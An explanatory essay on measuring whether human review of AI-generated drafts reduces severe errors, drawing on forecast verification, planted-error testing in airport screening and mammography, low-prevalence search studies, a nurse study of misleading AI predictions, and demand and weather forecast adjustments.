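The forecaster who always predicts extreme rain scores perfectly on extreme days but terribly overall. No other constant forecast beats the honest 5%, but it scores barely better than a forecast that extreme rain never happens, so distinguishing the two would take many days of data. Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on weighted scores were often no better at detecting the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary scores.

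An evaluator can apply the same idea to losses by averaging how far each output's loss exceeds the harm threshold, counting zero for outputs below it. With a threshold of 50 and a loss of 100 for every severe error, the average is 0.50 without review and 1.40 after the random reviewer's replacements. Like expected shortfall, this measure covers all the outputs, so it includes the errors that reviewers introduce.

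When a score counts false alarms, the results still depend on how heavily it penalises them. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI weather models with a physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the heat records it predicted did not occur. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%, and 29% of those it predicted did not occur. The physics-based model generally scored better than the AI models when the researchers scored only actual records. At longer forecast ranges, it scored worse than all three on a threshold-weighted squared error, which penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models had roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in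 how readily they predicted them.

The net change in the before-and-after table gives a rescue and an introduced error equal weight. That is reasonable if an introduced error does as much harm as a rescue prevents. An organisation that considers the harms unequal should state its weights before the study.

### What no score can detect

Proper scoring rules, on which an honest forecast does at least as well on average as any other, cannot assess some properties of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that two forecasts can have almost the same expected score even though their tails are completely different.

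The proof mixes a small share λ of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. The mixture has a heavy tail however small λ is, but its expected score approaches that of the true distribution as λ shrinks. For example, suppose losses never exceed 100, but a forecast adds a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 1,000,000. This worsens the unweighted version of the score above by only about a millionth of a point, although that chance, if real, would raise the mean loss by a full point.

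The result applies to features such as the largest possible loss and how slowly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles and expected shortfall are less extreme and easier to assess. Evaluators can therefore compare reviewers on the worst 1% of outputs, but a good average score is no evidence of how bad the worst output could be.

### Drafts that seem to improve by themselves

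The tendency of badly graded drafts to look better at a second grading, even if nobody has changed them, is called regression to the mean. If two graders' marks have the same average m, the same spread and a correlation of r, then as a rule

expected second grade = m + r × (first grade − m)

If the average loss is 20 and two graders' scores have a correlation of 0.6, a draft that the first grader scored at 80 will get about 56 on average from the second. An evaluator who had sent the draft for review between the two gradings might credit the reviewer with the 24-point improvement.

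The effect on rescue rates can be large. Take graders who miss 20% of severe errors and wrongly call 1% of other texts severe, as in the earlier example. If they grade the same 10,000 unchanged drafts twice, independently, the results will be about:

| First grading | Severe at second | Not severe at second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 65 | 114 | 179 |
| Not severe | 114 | 9,707 | 9,821 |

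The apparent rescue rate is 64%, even though nobody reviewed the drafts. The full table also contains 114 apparent introduced errors, which cancel the apparent rescues, so the net change is correctly zero. A study that follows only the 179 bad drafts would miss those introduced errors.

The solution is to have a second grader, who hasn't seen the first grader's marks, grade both the drafts and the reviewed outputs. The first grader's marks serve only to select the drafts, and the evaluator compares only the second grader's marks. In the example, the second grader would find about 65 severe errors among the 179 drafts, and about 65 after review if the reviewers had changed nothing. If the reviewers had corrected 60% of the severe errors, the count would fall to about 27, a drop of 58%.

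The baseline has to come from a grade that was not used to choose the drafts. If we follow only the 65 drafts that both graders call severe, we have used both grades to choose them, and a third grader would call only about 51 of them severe even if they were unchanged.

A comparison group also helps account for regression to the mean. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* selected cases for its test because physicians had rated them as errors, so this effect may have inflated the share that later seemed resolved. The inflation should be about equal for detailed corrections and bare rejections, so the gap between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

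### Limiting the harm an AI does to a person's judgment

Reviewers can introduce errors into good drafts, and bad drafts can mislead reviewers who would have been right without them. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses the term "counterfactual harm" for cases where a person who would have succeeded alone fails when using the aid. This is harder to measure than introduced errors, because the original draft can be compared with the reviewed version, but nobody can see what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and examining changes from right to wrong as well as corrections.

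Straitouri and colleagues go further and cap the harm in advance. Their aid gives people a shortlist of answers and requires them to choose from it, so it does harm when it leaves out a right answer that the person would have given. The researchers assume that removing wrong answers from the list never makes a person miss the right one. They can then estimate the harm from people's unaided answers alone. If n is the number of test cases, and k is the number in which the person was right but the shortlist left out their answer, a shortlist rule is acceptable when

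(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap

With 999 test cases and a cap of 1%, k can be at most 9. A cap of 0.01%, which might suit severe errors, needs at least 9,999 cases even if the shortlist never leaves out a right answer.

The cap can reduce accuracy. When people labelled blurry photographs, every shortlist that left out any option did some harm, and the shortlists that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% cap. Straitouri and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated all wrong answers as equally harmful.

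*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) also requires the AI to be useful. The person first lists the answers they consider plausible, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The method sets separate limits on how often the AI removes a right answer the person listed and how often it fails to add one the person missed. The shortest lists that satisfy both limits come from applying two cutoffs, one for answers the person listed and one for answers they didn't.

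*Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations in which both sides revise their lists. The algorithm receives the right answer after each case. If the AI had dropped that answer from the person's list, the algorithm loosens the cutoff so that later lists keep more of the person's answers. Otherwise it tightens the cutoff slightly. However people behave, the harm rate over T cases can't exceed the cap by more than (1 + η) / (ηT), where η is the size of the adjustments.

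Noorani and colleagues tested the 2026 method on 50 people who estimated how many shapes were in a cluttered picture after seeing it for a second. With the cap at 5%, people whose first guess included the right number abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the AI included it and in 35.3% when the AI left it out. Harder pictures may explain part of the difference. But people randomly assigned to a version with a 30% cap also abandoned right answers more often, which suggests that the AI's omissions contributed.

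The method limits errors in the AI's lists, not in people's final decisions. It also needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it doesn't suit free text such as letters or visit notes. Users can write a rule that applies only to certain answers, such as diagnoses that are fatal if missed, but the cap would still be an average over all cases. If one patient in 1,000 had such a disease, the AI could drop the right diagnosis every time and stay far below a 5% cap. Users would need to apply the cap to those patients separately or set it well below 0.1%.

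## Sampling rare errors and planting known ones

A small study of a rare error often contains no example of it. If 1% of drafts have a severe error, the chance that 50 randomly chosen drafts include none is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. A larger sample solves the problem but takes a lot of grading, so evaluators also select risky drafts or plant errors.

### How many outputs to grade

Finding no severe errors in a sample doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time is about

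p = 3 / n

By the rule of three, 50 clean outputs rule out only error rates above about 6%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 300 clean outputs, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000.

The rule is especially useful for introduced errors. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 severe errors in 10,000 drafts, and graders find no introduced errors in a sample of 300 sound drafts. The introduced-error rate could be as high as 1%, or 99 errors among the 9,900 sound drafts. Graders would have to check about 500 sound drafts and find no introduced errors before the evaluator could conclude that review lowers the total number of severe errors.

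When there are some errors of both kinds, McNemar's test can show whether review changed the number of severe errors. It uses only the outputs that review changed from severe to not severe or the reverse. If review made no difference to the total, each of these would be as likely to be a rescue as an introduced error, like a coin toss. With b rescues and c introduced errors, the test statistic is

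(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Reviewer C rescues 60 of 10,000 drafts and spoils 20, which gives 40² / 80 = 20. In a sample of 1,000 drafts, C would typically rescue six and spoil two, which gives 4² / 8 = 2, below the threshold.

To plan a study of C, the evaluator can work out how many changed cases it needs. Three quarters of C's changed cases are rescues. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the number is

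(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25))² / (0.75 − 0.5)² ≈ 29

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for 5% significance and 80% power. C rescues 0.6% of outputs and spoils 0.2%, so 29 changed cases require about 29 / 0.008, or some 3,600 outputs. An exact version of the test, which is more reliable for counts this small, needs a few more. For Reviewer B, who makes the same rescues but introduces no errors, about 1,300 outputs are enough, because six rescues and no introduced errors are already significant.

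Grading the same items before and after review greatly reduces the number of items needed. Comparing a batch of C's reviewed outputs with a separate batch of unreviewed drafts would require about 7,800 in each.

Graders can also skip most of the 3,600 outputs if they only want the net change, because a draft the reviewer left untouched can't be a rescue or contain an introduced error. If C edits 10% of drafts, graders need to check only about 360, which software can find by comparing the versions before and after review. But to calculate the rescue rate, graders need to know how many severe errors C missed, and some of those will be in drafts that C never edited.

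### Grading more of the risky drafts

One way to find missed errors cheaply is to oversample, which means grading a larger share of the drafts that are likely to be dangerous. Suppose an automatic flag marks 500 of the 10,000 drafts, and these contain 80 of the 100 severe errors. The evaluator grades 250 drafts at random from each group:

| | Drafts | Severe errors | Drafts graded | Severe errors found, on average | Weight |
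|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 80 | 250 | 40 | 2 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 20 | 250 | 0.5 | 38 |

A random sample of 500 drafts would contain only about five severe errors. The oversampled one contains about 40, but treating it as a random sample would greatly exaggerate the severe-error rate. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each graded draft by the number of drafts it represents, which is 500 / 250 = 2 in the flagged group and 9,500 / 250 = 38 in the unflagged group. Adding up the weights of the drafts with severe errors gives an estimate of the total number of severe errors that is right on average.

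Any single estimate may be far off, because one severe error found in the unflagged sample counts as much as 19 found in the flagged sample. If graders find 40 severe errors in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged sample, the estimate is 80. They find none in the unflagged sample 59% of the time. If they find one there, the estimate rises to 118, and if they find two, to 156. The estimate's standard error, a measure of how far it typically falls from the truth, is about 28, which is still lower than the 43 for a random sample of 500. Grading about 150 flagged and 350 unflagged drafts would reduce it slightly further, to 26.

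The rescue rate is just as sensitive. Suppose the reviewer rescues 60 of the 80 flagged errors but none of the 20 unflagged ones, perhaps because errors that the flag misses are also hard for people to see. The true rescue rate is 60%. If the sample includes no severe errors from the unflagged group, the estimate will be about 75%. If it includes one, the estimate falls to 60 / 118, or 51%. Evaluators should therefore report the two groups separately and state how many severe errors they found in each. If they find none in 250 unflagged drafts, the rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 114 severe errors in the whole unflagged group.

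Reviewers introduce errors mostly into drafts that were sound and that the flag passed, so evaluators should oversample edited drafts as well as risky ones. Oversampling works for any rare outcome. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) oversampled test images that airport screeners had missed to get enough examples. Misses were only about a tenth of all the test images, so the researchers made them a quarter of their sample of 600 and then corrected the results for the oversampling.

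### When a few reviewers check all the drafts

Results from drafts that the same person reviews are not independent, because careful reviewers catch more errors than careless ones. Suppose ten reviewers each receive ten drafts with severe errors, and six of them rescue every draft while the other four rescue none. The rescue rate is 60%. If the evaluator treats the 100 drafts as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%. That interval is too narrow, because the study observed only ten people, and another ten might have included more careless ones.

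A cluster bootstrap accounts for this. The evaluator draws ten reviewers at random from the original ten, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each time a reviewer is drawn, the evaluator includes all their drafts. The evaluator calculates the rescue rate for this group, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the example, the range is 30% to 90%. Drawing individual drafts instead of reviewers would give roughly the 50% to 70% interval again.

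McNemar's test also assumes independent items, so the cluster bootstrap is a better way to judge the net change when a few people review many drafts. If the sample is weighted, the evaluator recalculates the weighted estimate in each round. With few reviewers, bootstrap intervals still tend to be too narrow, and recruiting more reviewers is better than giving each one more drafts. The bootstrap also can't produce errors that the sample doesn't contain. If graders found no severe errors among the unflagged drafts, no round will contain any from that group, and the interval won't account for the 114 that might exist.

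### Planting known errors

Evaluators can also put severe errors into drafts themselves. With 100 planted errors, they can estimate a rescue rate to within about ten percentage points. The AI in the example would have to write 10,000 drafts to make that many severe errors. Evaluators also know where each planted error is, so graders can't overlook it. Planting does not show how often the AI makes severe errors, so it can't replace a sample of ordinary drafts. Evaluators can also plant a wrong AI suggestion instead of a wrong draft, as researchers have done with mammograms.

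Airports routinely test screeners with planted threats. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was fake. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, American airports must check each screener's results monthly and retrain anyone who finds less than a target percentage of these images. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that at many European airports, screeners who fall below the minimum must also pass an X-ray test before they return to work.

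Fake threats can be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate their 600 images, and 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than when it put it in a bag (8%).

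The researchers conclude that the detection rate for fakes, 88% at this airport, probably overstates the rate for real threats. The unrealistic images can explain only part of the 88%. Even if screeners caught every one of them, they still caught about 82% of the other fakes. Screeners who do better on the fakes also do better on a certification test, so the fakes may be more reliable for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

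For AI drafts, the most realistic planted errors are probably ones the AI has made before. The evaluator can take severe errors that graders found in earlier drafts and put them into new drafts of the same kind, changing any other sentences that would give them away. A colleague who doesn't know which drafts were altered can then try to pick them out. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe a similar approach for airports, where staff combine images of bags and threats in advance and check the results before using them.

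The evaluator should choose the planted errors before the study and not adjust them in response to the results. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) replaces images that most screeners spot with harder ones and reconsiders images they often miss, in case those are unrealistically difficult. That makes sense for training, but dropping the hardest errors during an evaluation would raise the rescue rate even if reviewers got no better.

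Planted errors must never reach users. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They gave the cases invented names and numbers and kept the cases out of official reports. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on one, the system revealed that it was a test. The radiologists had consented to the study, and none reported recognising a planted case.

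The version of an AI draft with the planted error should exist only inside the review tool. When the reviewer submits a decision, the tool should discard that version and send the original draft for an ordinary review. The system that releases outputs should also block anything with a test label, so that a software fault delays a draft instead of sending out a dangerous one. If the test output is a command, approving it should run it only in an isolated copy of the system, or not at all.

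Someone also has to check that the planting is happening. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no threat-projection results in fiscal year 2013. TSA said this was because it had to switch the tests off on new X-ray machines with incompatible software, and because older machines could not upload results automatically. GAO reported that TSA issued new data-collection procedures in October 2016.

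### Why a test with many errors is too easy

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in 2005, in an experiment that *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) summarises. Later studies found the same pattern in other tasks, including the detection of road hazards and skin lesions. Three results show how large the effect can be:

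| Task | Common targets | Missed | Rare targets | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe's 2005 experiment | 50% of images | 7% | 1% of images | 30% |
| Reading mammograms | 50% of cases | 12% | about 1% of cases | 30% |
| Game with 78 illegal items | above 1% frequency | 8% | below 0.15% frequency | 73% |

The mammogram figures, from Evans and colleagues, matter most for review because the readers were professionals doing their real job. The 100 planted cases were spread over nine months and raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in about three hours in a laboratory, knowing it was a study. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at work, and at least one of the six found each of the other eight.

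The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but Evans and colleagues argue that the other differences are unlikely to explain the result, since radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. The team could not run a fairer test because radiologists would notice at once if half the patients in a normal clinic had cancer.

The figures for the game, from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, suggest that the frequency of each kind of target matters, not just the overall frequency. According to the same article, any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees wrong dates in visit notes may still miss a rare wrong dose.

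People may miss rare targets because they give up the search sooner when they rarely find anything, or because they need stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose mind wandering as a third explanation. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and interrupted them after a quarter of the displays to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups.

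All these studies are about searching images, which is a different task from reading a draft. The effect probably applies to text as well, because readers' minds can also wander and readers can stop checking carefully after hundreds of harmless drafts, but its size is much less certain.

A test in which half the drafts contain severe errors will therefore probably overstate how vigilant reviewers are at work. If the mammogram figures applied to the 100 severe errors in the running example, the test would predict 12 misses, but reviewers would miss 30 at work. The effect also makes it harder for review to keep its value as AI improves. The earlier example of a better AI assumed that the rescue rate would stay the same when severe errors became ten times rarer, but it would probably fall. Reviewers may also raise fewer false alarms, and so introduce fewer errors. In the mammogram study, radiologists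 wrongly reported 20% of the healthy cases at work and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, splitting images into halves and making people wait before answering. Results are mixed on whether a second person helps.

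### How often to plant errors

Planting errors frequently seems to improve detection, which is a problem for measurement because the test then changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students look for two letters, T and O, each present in 10% of ordinary displays. They then mixed 50 planted displays in with 150 ordinary ones. One letter appeared in 80% of the planted displays and the other in the remaining 20%. On ordinary displays, detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change that was not statistically significant. In another version, detection of a letter that the researchers never planted did not improve. False alarms remained very rare throughout.

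These results suggest that planting wrong doses would make reviewers better at finding wrong doses but not at finding omitted allergies. The planted errors should therefore cover the main kinds of severe error that the AI makes, and evaluators should report the rescue rate for each kind. An organisation that plants only one kind could score very well on it while its reviewers remain just as likely to miss other kinds.

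More frequent planting can also make people report more errors that aren't there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two ways of screening for simulated tumours, which were present in 4% of images. In one, two people checked each image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person checked each image, with enough planted tumours added that 44% of all the images contained one. Hits and false alarms both rose with planting, and people's ability to tell tumours from harmless shapes stayed about the same. Planting can still be useful, since it roughly matched a method that uses two people per image.

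To measure reviewers' ordinary vigilance, evaluators should plant errors rarely, as Evans and colleagues did. If 1% of drafts already have severe errors, planting one more in every 1,000 drafts raises the rate only to about 1.1%, but collecting 100 planted errors then takes 100,000 drafts. Planting one in every 200 drafts raises the rate to about 1.5% and takes only 20,000 drafts. Evaluators who can't wait that long could randomly assign reviewers to different planting rates and see whether those who get more planted errors catch a larger share of them.

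The organisation can plant errors more often to keep reviewers alert, but it then has to keep planting them after the study, because a rescue rate measured during frequent planting applies only while the planting continues. Chen and Howe cite evidence that the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images.

Researchers can tell reviewers about planted errors immediately or at the end of the study. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, planting errors helped even without feedback, but people who got feedback were more accurate overall (75.1% against 68.0%). Immediate feedback is therefore useful for keeping reviewers alert. In a study of ordinary vigilance, it is better to give feedback at the end, because each message reminds reviewers that there are errors to find.

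### Joint Activity Testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods developed Joint Activity Testing, another way to study rare AI failures. People work with an AI on cases where it does well, cases where it is mediocre and cases where it fails, and the researchers look at each level of AI performance separately. Like oversampling, this puts far more failures into the test than people would meet at work. The results don't need reweighting because the test is meant to show what people do when the AI fails, not how often it fails.

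Their largest study, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, appeared in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each of them assessed ten historical intensive-care cases, and everyone could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. AI Frontiers lists four forms of assistance:

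- no AI help
- a percentage from the AI, predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's readings
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. The study reported the AI's effect as a percentage of how well people told the two groups apart without it.

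Suppose that, without AI, nurses rated emergencies 8 on average and other cases 4, a gap of 4 points. The most accurate predictions improved performance by 53% to 67%, which would widen the gap to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. The most misleading predictions reduced performance by 96% to 120%. The smaller drop would leave a gap of about 0.2 points, and the larger would make it −0.8, with nurses more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

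The annotations did little to protect people from bad predictions. Adding them to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the AI's prediction. Rayo attributes this to the display, which showed the prediction as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else.

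When the researchers tested nurses and the AI separately, the two seemed to complement each other, because the nurses easily handled some cases that the AI got wrong. But when the nurses saw a misleading prediction, they got those same cases wrong too. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers say in AI Frontiers that the cause was neither a lack of effort nor a conscious decision to defer to the AI.

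An average hides this more when fewer predictions are misleading. The middle of each range is a 60% improvement with good predictions and a 108% decline with misleading ones. If every prediction is either as good or as misleading as those in the study, and 1% are misleading, the average improvement is still 58%. It stays above zero until more than about a third of the predictions are misleading.

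The researchers warn against relying on patches for the failures a joint test reveals, because every test misses some failures and a patch can create new ones. They would rather help professionals notice and recover from AI errors. They acknowledge that joint tests are slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone.

The nurse study is a limited guide to everyday work. Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience helps. The researchers say other studies have not found that it reliably does. The test was also short, so a single misleading prediction in ten cases meant an error rate of 10%. Nurses who met one in every thousand cases might have even more trouble noticing it.

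## Evidence from weather and demand forecasting

For decades, people at weather services and at companies that forecast sales have adjusted machine forecasts. In this form of human review, the computer's forecast is the draft, the adjusted forecast is the reviewed output, and the loss is the gap between the forecast and what then happened. No panel has to grade the outputs, because both versions can be compared with the actual weather or sales. The records mostly show what review adds to the machine's forecast. They seldom include forecasts people made without a computer, which would be needed to tell whether the machine helps people forecast.

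### How planners change demand forecasts

Many companies use software to forecast demand for each product. Managers from sales, marketing and production then adjust the forecasts to account for things the software leaves out, such as a coming promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Managers were much less likely to improve a forecast by raising it than by lowering it, which suggests that they were too optimistic about sales.

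*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that three manufacturers adjusted 61% to 92% of their monthly forecasts, and a retailer adjusted 8% to 14% of its weekly ones. When the manufacturers' planners adjusted a forecast upward, demand exceeded the software's forecast only 55% of the time for small adjustments and 74% of the time for large ones. The retailer's small upward adjustments went in the right direction only 36% of the time.

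The table shows the errors before and after adjustment, as percentages of actual demand. The means leave out the most extreme 2%.

| Adjustment | Mean before | Mean after | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

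When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean error rose by about a third. Fildes and colleagues attribute much of the damage to a few extremely harmful adjustments. When the planners lowered forecasts, they corrected many of the software's most extreme errors. In the later months set aside for testing, these downward adjustments cut the manufacturers' mean error from 52.6% to 29.8%, while the median fell only from 19.2% to 18.3%. The median therefore shows little of the effect of the large errors that planners introduced or removed.

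The researchers tried several remedies on the test months. Blocking the smaller half of adjustments didn't help, partly because many small downward adjustments were in the right direction. Halving every adjustment limited the damage from upward ones but lost much of the benefit of downward ones. A statistical model that learned how much weight to give each company's adjustments worked best overall. But for the manufacturers' upward adjustments, even this model did only about as well as the software alone, with a mean error of 32.9% against 32.3%.

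The retailer's results may make its planners look worse than they were, because they often entered the amount they wanted in stock instead of the amount they expected to sell. Entering more than they expected to sell can be sensible if running out costs more than having stock left over, but scoring that number as a forecast counts the safety margin as an error.

Later data are not much more encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, particularly large ones, again did better than upward ones. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. This weakens the common argument that human review helps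 because people know things the machine doesn't, since they may know those things and still adjust for the wrong reasons.

### Why the same adjustments look good or bad

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, show how much the verdict depends on the error measure. They studied 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products from a European supplier of household and personal care goods. Planners had adjusted 69% of them. The table gives the error before and after adjustment, again leaving the most extreme 2% out of the means:

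| Measure | All adjustments | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error | 34.5% → 37.2% | 31.0% → 40.6% | 48.7% → 30.1% |
| Median percentage error | 25.0% → 20.0% | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% |
| Average relative error | 1.00 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 |

The planners made the forecasts worse by the mean percentage error but clearly better by the median. The last row, the measure that Davydenko and Fildes prefer, shows a 10% improvement.

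A percentage error divides the miss by actual demand, so it can be very large when demand is low. If a company forecasts sales of 40 units and sells 10, the error is 300%. If it forecasts 700 and sells 1,000, the error is only 30%, although it missed by 300 units instead of 30. A month with no sales has no percentage error, because one can't divide by zero, so the measure excludes that month even if the company had made thousands of units.

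Percentage errors also favour low forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes cite an example in which demand is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50. A forecast of 30 misses by 10 units on average and a forecast of 22 misses by 11.6, but the forecast of 22 has the lower mean percentage error (38% against 44%). This bias makes upward adjustments look worse than they are, because the most harmful ones tend to come when demand turns out low, which inflates their percentage errors.

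The median isn't inflated by extreme percentage errors, but it also doesn't reflect how large the errors in the worse half are. Suppose five forecasts have errors of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and planners' adjustments change these to 5%, 15%, 25%, 80% and 200%. The median error falls from 30% to 25%, even though the mean rises from 30% to 65%.

Davydenko and Fildes instead compare each product with itself. For product i, rᵢ is the average absolute error after adjustment divided by the average before it, and nᵢ is the number of adjusted forecasts. Their measure is the weighted geometric mean of these ratios:

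average relative error = exp[Σ nᵢ ln(rᵢ) / Σ nᵢ]

A value below 1 means that adjustments helped. If planners halve the error on one product and double it on another, and both have the same number of forecasts, the result is 1. That is reasonable for judging relative changes, but if both products started with an error of 10 units, the total error has risen from 20 to 25.

### When to ignore outliers

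The measure is robust to outliers, which is the opposite of tail weighting. Suppose planners adjust forecasts for 100 products that have equal errors and equal numbers of forecasts. They reduce the error by 10% on 99 products and make it 100 times as large on the other. The average relative error is 0.94, which looks like a 6% improvement, although the total error has nearly doubled. Davydenko and Fildes also suggest leaving out the most extreme 5% of products at each end, which would exclude the product whose error grew and show a 10% improvement.

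A robust measure is appropriate when extreme values are artifacts of the calculation, or when the question is whether planners usually help. Tail weighting is better when extreme values represent serious harm, such as a hospital running out of a drug. Davydenko and Fildes themselves note that the focus may shift to extremes when a company has to ensure a minimum level of supply.

Even in a tail-weighted metric, the loss has to measure harm. The worst 1% of percentage errors could come mostly from months when a product hardly sold. The worst 1% of shortages, measured in units or in patients left without treatment, would be much more informative.

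### Weather forecasters and strong baselines

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) compared US government forecasters, who edit computer forecasts, with a statistically corrected version of the main US weather model. For maximum temperatures several days ahead, the forecasters' frequent small changes reduced the error by about 5%. Their rare changes of more than 8°F (4.4°C) usually went in the right direction and reduced the error by nearly 15%.

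An average over all the changes would hide the larger gain. Grouping forecasts by the size of the change also avoids the forecaster's dilemma, because the forecasters made each change before anyone knew the outcome.

Forecasters can look good just because they have newer data, so Novak and colleagues also compared forecasts issued at different times. An early version of the human forecast was 7% to 9% better than a computer forecast issued eight hours earlier. It was still 4% to 5% better than one issued four hours after it, so newer data can't explain the whole improvement.

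The forecasters did less well against stronger automatic forecasts. An ensemble combines many computer forecasts, and bias correction removes errors that a model makes repeatedly. For temperature, the software kept a running estimate of the error at each place and subtracted it from new forecasts:

new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × latest error

The forecasters had beaten every model in the comparison before this correction, but with it the European weather centre's ensemble was significantly more accurate than they were for maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead.

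The results for rain were similar. Over two decades, the forecasters had beaten two US models by 20% to 40% at predicting an inch or more of rain in a day, on a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. But they did no better than a bias-corrected ensemble that was available about an hour before their own forecast. This was true even for extreme rain of three inches or more in a day.

The measured value of review therefore depends heavily on the quality of the draft. Someone who improves a biased forecast by 15% may be making a correction that simple arithmetic could make. Novak and colleagues compared the large temperature changes only with the weaker baseline, so the 15% improvement doesn't show that those changes needed a person.

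At the retailer in the 2006 demand study, planners' downward adjustments reduced the mean error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given 24.5%. Evaluators should therefore compare human review with the best automatic process the organisation could realistically run, including simple corrections for errors the AI is known to make.

Human forecasters may still help in unusual situations. Novak and colleagues point out that automatic corrections work best on recurring errors and do poorly when there are few similar cases to learn from. Those cases can matter most, such as whether a snowstorm will hit a city. The study also covered only rain and temperature, and its comparison with the best ensembles lasted at most two years. It is good evidence against a general human advantage, but weaker evidence about whether humans help with the most unusual storms.

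### Hurricane forecasters and AI

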